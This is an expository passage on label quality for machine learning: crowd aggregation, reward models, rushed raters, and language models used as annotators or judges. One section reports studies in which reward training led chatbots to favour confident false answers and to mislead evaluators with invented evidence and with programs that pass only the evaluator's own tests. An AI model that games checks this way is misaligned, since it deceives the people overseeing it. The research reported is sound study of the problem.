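Published comparisons of these methods are less informative than they look. Each method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, and a builder without gold labels can tune them only with crowd labels. Herde and colleagues tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five real datasets, covering music, scenes, lookalike animals, news and film reviews. None of the 15 earlier studies they list tuned settings systematically using only crowd labels. Some used default settings, and others tuned with true labels.

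Default settings did consistently badly, and tuning changed which method won. On the news collection, the method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the ninth rose to first. Tuning with crowd labels alone worked nearly as well as tuning with true labels, especially when Herde and colleagues averaged the rankings from several ways of scoring the settings. A builder should therefore try several settings before concluding that a method doesn't work.

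Training on majority labels ranked last under every method used to choose the settings. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that majority vote is often good enough, but most of the 35 versions had at most two ratings per item, so a vote could do little to correct errors. Some versions also kept only the workers' worst answers, and the ranking doesn't show how large the differences were.

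### Reward models

A reward model, such as the preference model that Anthropic trained, learns to score chatbot answers from raters' choices between them. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A two-point lead, for example, means raters choose A 88% of the time. Training finds the scores that make the actual choices as probable as possible.

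Random errors shrink the differences between scores but keep their order. If raters click the wrong answer 20% of the time, option A wins 73% of the choices instead of 88%, and its lead in score falls from two points to about one.

A preference that raters share becomes part of the score. Suppose accuracy adds one point to an answer's appeal to raters, and sounding confident adds 1.5. A confident false answer then scores half a point higher than a cautious true one, and raters choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more choices measures that gap more precisely but does not remove it.

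The next stage of training can turn this slight preference into a near-certainty. Developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

original probability × exp(r / β)

If β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, a half-point lead multiplies the odds of the false answer by e⁵, or about 148. A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would now give the false one more than 99% of the time, even though 38% of raters preferred the true one.

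The same formula shows which features will become more common. As the penalty weakens, the average amount of a feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. A yes-or-no feature therefore becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes recent work by Shapira and colleagues that derives a similar condition for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user. It also cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

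Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under stress may start to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer quick emotional validation. They have no data on this yet. If the shift happened often enough, and usually in the same direction, averaging the ratings would not remove it, even if every rater judged independently.

### Confident answers and rushed raters

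Hosking and colleagues measured the effect of tone by using hidden instructions to make some chatbot replies assertive and others cautious. Workers checked 1,500 replies for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of replies in which the workers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Workers | Hosking and colleagues |
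|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' figures are based on at most about 60 replies per row, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the workers' figures are based on several times as many. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the study's pay rates, a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of replies, looking for several kinds of error in each.

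Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with workers' ratings of a reply's overall quality. By the covariance rule, a reward model trained on such ratings would push a chatbot towards a more assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies workers rated equally good. They called this evidence of the effect preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

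In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models for human approval and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after this training. In one task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

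| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading | Public preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | Simulated evaluator | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first reward, evaluators in the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

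The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task each time and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reward training in general.

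The trained models had become better at passing people's checks. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. In the programming task, one trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

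The programming result is the less direct of the two because its reward used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, and so rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current chatbots, but the weakness in the raters has persisted. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening words of a chatbot's reply to a hard trivia question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied heavily on confident wording in all five languages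 tested, yet GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it expressed with strong certainty, and two smaller models were wrong in 39% and 49%. The study measured reliance, not labelling, but a rater who relies on tone will make the same mistake. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, which used a 2026 model, lay raters also overlooked much of what trained raters noticed.

AI labs' move to vetted experts should reduce errors from missing knowledge, but it may do less about errors from haste. The evaluators in the reading task were already skilled readers, and the correct answers they missed came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. For that task, more time would probably have helped more than better qualifications.

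Rating medical answers takes both expertise and time, which is expensive. At $400 an hour, having one physician spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 answers would cost about $667,000, twice as much as five one-minute ratings per answer. A lab that pays for the expertise but not the time may get a reward model that gives higher scores to answers that look right to a physician at a glance.

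## When raters use language models, or are replaced by them

A rater who lacks time and medical knowledge can paste an answer about lung surgery into a chatbot and click whatever it recommends. The builder can also show raters a language model's suggested label and ask them to approve or correct it, or have the model label the answers without raters. The model's mistakes can end up in the labels in all three cases, but in the first case the builder doesn't know that a model was used.

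### Workers who pass on a chatbot's answer

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 Mechanical Turk workers in June 2023, paying $1 per summary. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's, and 15 when the researchers required 98% certainty. The well-known estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used language models comes from these two counts.

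The classifier was 99% accurate on test texts, and the workers' keystrokes supported its labels. It labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Most of the summaries it flagged as machine-written shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers had probably pasted them from somewhere else. However, the sample was very small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%. Five typed summaries are also too few to rule out frequent false alarms. The task was laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, which probably made copying from it more common than it would be on other tasks.

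A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copy-and-paste patterns suggested it.

| Date | Platform | Task | Suspected use |
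|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summary of about 100 words | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summary of about 100 words | 33–35% of 168 workers |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | 8% of 50 participants |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | 84% of 49 participants |

Both the task and the method of detection changed between the two Prolific figures, so they don't show that copying declined. The gap between the platforms in 2025 is too large to be chance, and all the participants had approval rates above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

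Preventive measures reduce workers' use of language models but don't eliminate it. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked some workers not to use a language model and showed them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy it as text. The estimated rate of use fell from 28% to 16%. Disabling copy and paste had a similar effect, but it also removes some of the best evidence of copying. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

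Researchers may also be looking for the wrong sign. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed model-written text, and 64% of those 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's data, participants suspected of using a model took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), although the difference was not statistically significant.

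These estimates all concern written text, and a click on "accurate" has no style to analyse. Copying may be rarer when a label takes only seconds, because pasting the item into a chatbot would take longer than guessing. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question that chatbots answer easily (67% correct, against 91% for everyone else). They had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading carefully, which would add random error in a labelling task.

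### Five copies of one opinion

Suppose a chatbot judges 80% of medical answers correctly. If five raters all relay its verdict, their majority verdict is wrong on 20% of the answers, compared with about 6% for five independent raters of the same accuracy. The five who relay the chatbot's verdict also agree unanimously every time. The effective number of raters is one, or slightly more if the chatbot sometimes changes its verdict when asked again.

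The chatbot's verdict can become the majority label on many items even when most raters are honest. If a third of raters submit the same chatbot verdict, at least three of the five raters will do so on 21% of items. If 84% of raters submit it, this happens on 97% of items.

Labels that workers copy from a chatbot can be as good as their own or better, since the chatbot may be more accurate about subcutaneous emphysema than they are. But the builder treats agreement among five workers as confirmation, even though they may have copied from the same chatbot. If the labels are used to evaluate a chatbot, that chatbot may also have produced some of them.

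Methods that infer reliability from agreement can reward copiers, because copiers agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that allows for this. The builder first has a model label the items, then scores each worker as follows:

1. Take only the items to which the model gave the same label, such as all the answers it called accurate.
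2. Measure how often the worker and another worker agree on the same item.
3. Subtract how often their labels match when each is judging a different item from that group.

Two careful workers agree more often on the same item than on different items, because both respond to the item's content. A copier calls every item in the group accurate, so the two agreement rates are equal and the score is zero.

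Zhang and colleagues tested the score by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4's answers, clicked at random or usually gave the most common label. On 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, the area under the ROC curve for telling workers from cheats averaged 0.85 with the new score and 0.68 with Dawid–Skene. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid–Skene's area was 0.41 or less, so it tended to rate the cheats above the real workers. The new score's advantage was smaller on hateful, offensive and toxic comments.

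The method works best when the builder uses the same model that the raters copied from. Even then, separate runs of that model share similarities that another run does not fully account for. The score also rewards any agreement that the model's labels don't explain, so laypeople who share a misconception that the model lacks would score well.

### Reviewing a suggested label

Showing raters a model's label openly avoids the secrecy, but it influences their judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident and shifted the distribution of labels towards the model's, but didn't make the workers faster.

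Reviewers' tendency to follow the model also distorts any test that uses the reviewed labels. Suppose a model is right on 80% of medical answers, and reviewers correct a quarter of its mistakes without rejecting any correct labels. The reviewed labels are then 85% accurate, but they match the model's on 95% of answers, so a builder who treats them as correct will conclude that the model is 95% accurate. In the experiment, scoring the models against assisted labels instead of unassisted ones raised F1 by up to 0.56 for some labels.

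A smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) did find that reviewing a model's labels saved time. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and later labelled text without seeing the model's answers. Unassisted work took about 50% longer, and agreement was only slightly lower. A test with two people and so few texts is weak evidence against the larger experiment, but reviewing may well be quicker when each text needs many labels.

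Beck's dissertation on annotation reports that annotators correct fewer errors when they must also supply the right value. Satisficing would explain this, since approving a wrong label with one click is easier than working out the right one. A builder could let reviewers flag a label as wrong and have someone else correct it.

Extra reviewers won't remove the anchoring if they all see the same suggestion. To measure it, the builder can have some raters label a random sample of items without suggestions and compare their labels with those made with suggestions.

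### A model against a well-run crowd

Many early comparisons between models and crowds put the crowd at a disadvantage by screening workers weakly and making no serious attempt to combine their ratings. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to do both properly in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They split 200 biomedical abstracts into 3,177 segments, each to be labelled as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The abstracts came from 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have seen them.

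The 415 Mechanical Turk workers had passed a qualification task. They worked in two groups with different interfaces, and each group supplied 20 labels per segment. After every batch, the researchers checked the work and removed poor performers. A biomedical expert provided the gold labels. GPT-4 alone labeled 83.6% of segments correctly, and a computer scientist who knew the scheme well labeled 85.9% correctly. The table gives the crowd's accuracy with the better interface, after the researchers discarded all labels from removed workers.

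| Way of combining labels | Crowd alone | Crowd plus GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Dawid–Skene | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| GLAD | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| MACE | 80.7% | 87.0% |
| One-coin Dawid–Skene | 81.5% | 87.5% |

The one-coin version estimates a single accuracy for each rater instead of a full confusion matrix, so it needs less data. The choice of method mattered so much because most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, little better than guessing among five categories. Majority vote counted these workers the same as the more accurate ones, while MACE and the one-coin method could largely discount them.

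Adding the crowd helped where its strengths differed from GPT-4's. The best crowd labels identified 85% of the findings, and GPT-4 identified 78%. But of the 16 combinations of interface and aggregation method, only two beat GPT-4 alone, and He and colleagues needed the expert's labels to know which two. Simply adding GPT-4 to the crowd's majority vote would have given accuracy far below GPT-4's own. The crowd cost $4,508, and GPT-4 cost $122.

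Newer models do better still on some tasks. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the best of more than 40 model configurations, Kimi K3, was right on 94.5% of 174 uses of "they", while the human majority vote was right on 86.2%. One of the 73 people scored 95.7%. Selecting the best of so many configurations slightly inflates its score, but the gap is wide. The people's explanations of difficult cases were still useful because they exposed inconsistencies in the researchers' categories.

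*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares 13 models with three doctoral students on tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61 among the students and 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and the models, excluding the weakest model. On the other seven tasks, it averaged 0.28 among the students and 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and the same 12 models. Models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the students. Clarifying the instructions for one task raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models close to that level.

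The researchers conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person should not automatically count as the model's mistake. That is reasonable, especially since the students had no training and no chance to discuss hard cases. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because people and models that read the same instructions may misread them in the same way. Results vary by task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that models did not necessarily resolve the difficulties people had. It recommends checking for every new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts.

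### Panels of models

Having several models vote is inexpensive, but models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Mixing different kinds of model does not solve the problem. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and the shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between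 the two. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less diverse.

Better weighting of models' ratings has the same limits as better weighting of people's. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates how well each model distinguishes good items from bad, using only the models' ratings. For each quality rated on a five-point scale, it needs one reliability figure and four thresholds per model, whereas Dawid–Skene needs a five-by-five table. It can therefore work with a few hundred items. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other score-combining methods tested. But like Dawid–Skene, it assumes that errors are independent, so it could score polished answers too highly if most of the models favour them.

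Disagreement between models is still useful for finding doubtful items. *Observational Equivalence* recommends sending those items to people and reporting a range when some remain ambiguous. Suppose models clearly label 1,800 of 10,000 comments offensive and another 1,000 are ambiguous. The offensive share is 18% if none of the ambiguous comments are counted as offensive and 28% if all of them are. This range allows for ambiguity but not for errors that the models share. Reviewing only disagreements would have missed all 51 items on which the nine judges were unanimously wrong.

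### Whose judgement checks the model

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, propose a vote among models for collections too large for people to label. Eleven models' majority vote scored an F1 of 0.987 at sorting encyclopedia summaries into 14 categories. The researchers nevertheless say that agreement between models does not imply validity, and strongly recommend a check against human labels where these exist. The test collections had also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

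Every favourable result for models depends on a comparison with experts' ratings. Kumar and colleagues had experts' ratings of empathy, so they could say that models judged it about as well as the experts did. Narayanan needed scores from both SummEval panels to show that a model's scores tracked the experts' and not the crowd's. For rating medical accuracy, a good model could reasonably replace a lay crowd if physicians checked a random sample of its ratings.

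Labels for offensiveness are meant to measure people's reactions, which a model can only predict. The predictions may be cheap and accurate, but a builder can check their accuracy only by asking people, and must ask again as attitudes change or the system reaches a new audience. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on toxic comments and chatbot preferences, pairs of people agreed in ways that none of the five models' labels could account for. Those models are now old, and newer ones may capture more of that agreement.

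When Xu and Malkin's survey asked how drone operators should handle their data, ordinary participants mentioned deletion nearly three times as often as suspected chatbot users did. The suspected users' answers covered more themes but were more alike. Most of these users came from Mechanical Turk, so the platform may explain part of these differences. Even so, a summary of the suspected users' answers would have understated how many people wanted their data deleted.

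The people who check a model must also do the work themselves, without using a language model. If a builder hired Mechanical Turk workers for this in 2025, many of them might have used chatbots, and the builder would then mostly have been comparing one chatbot's answers with another's.
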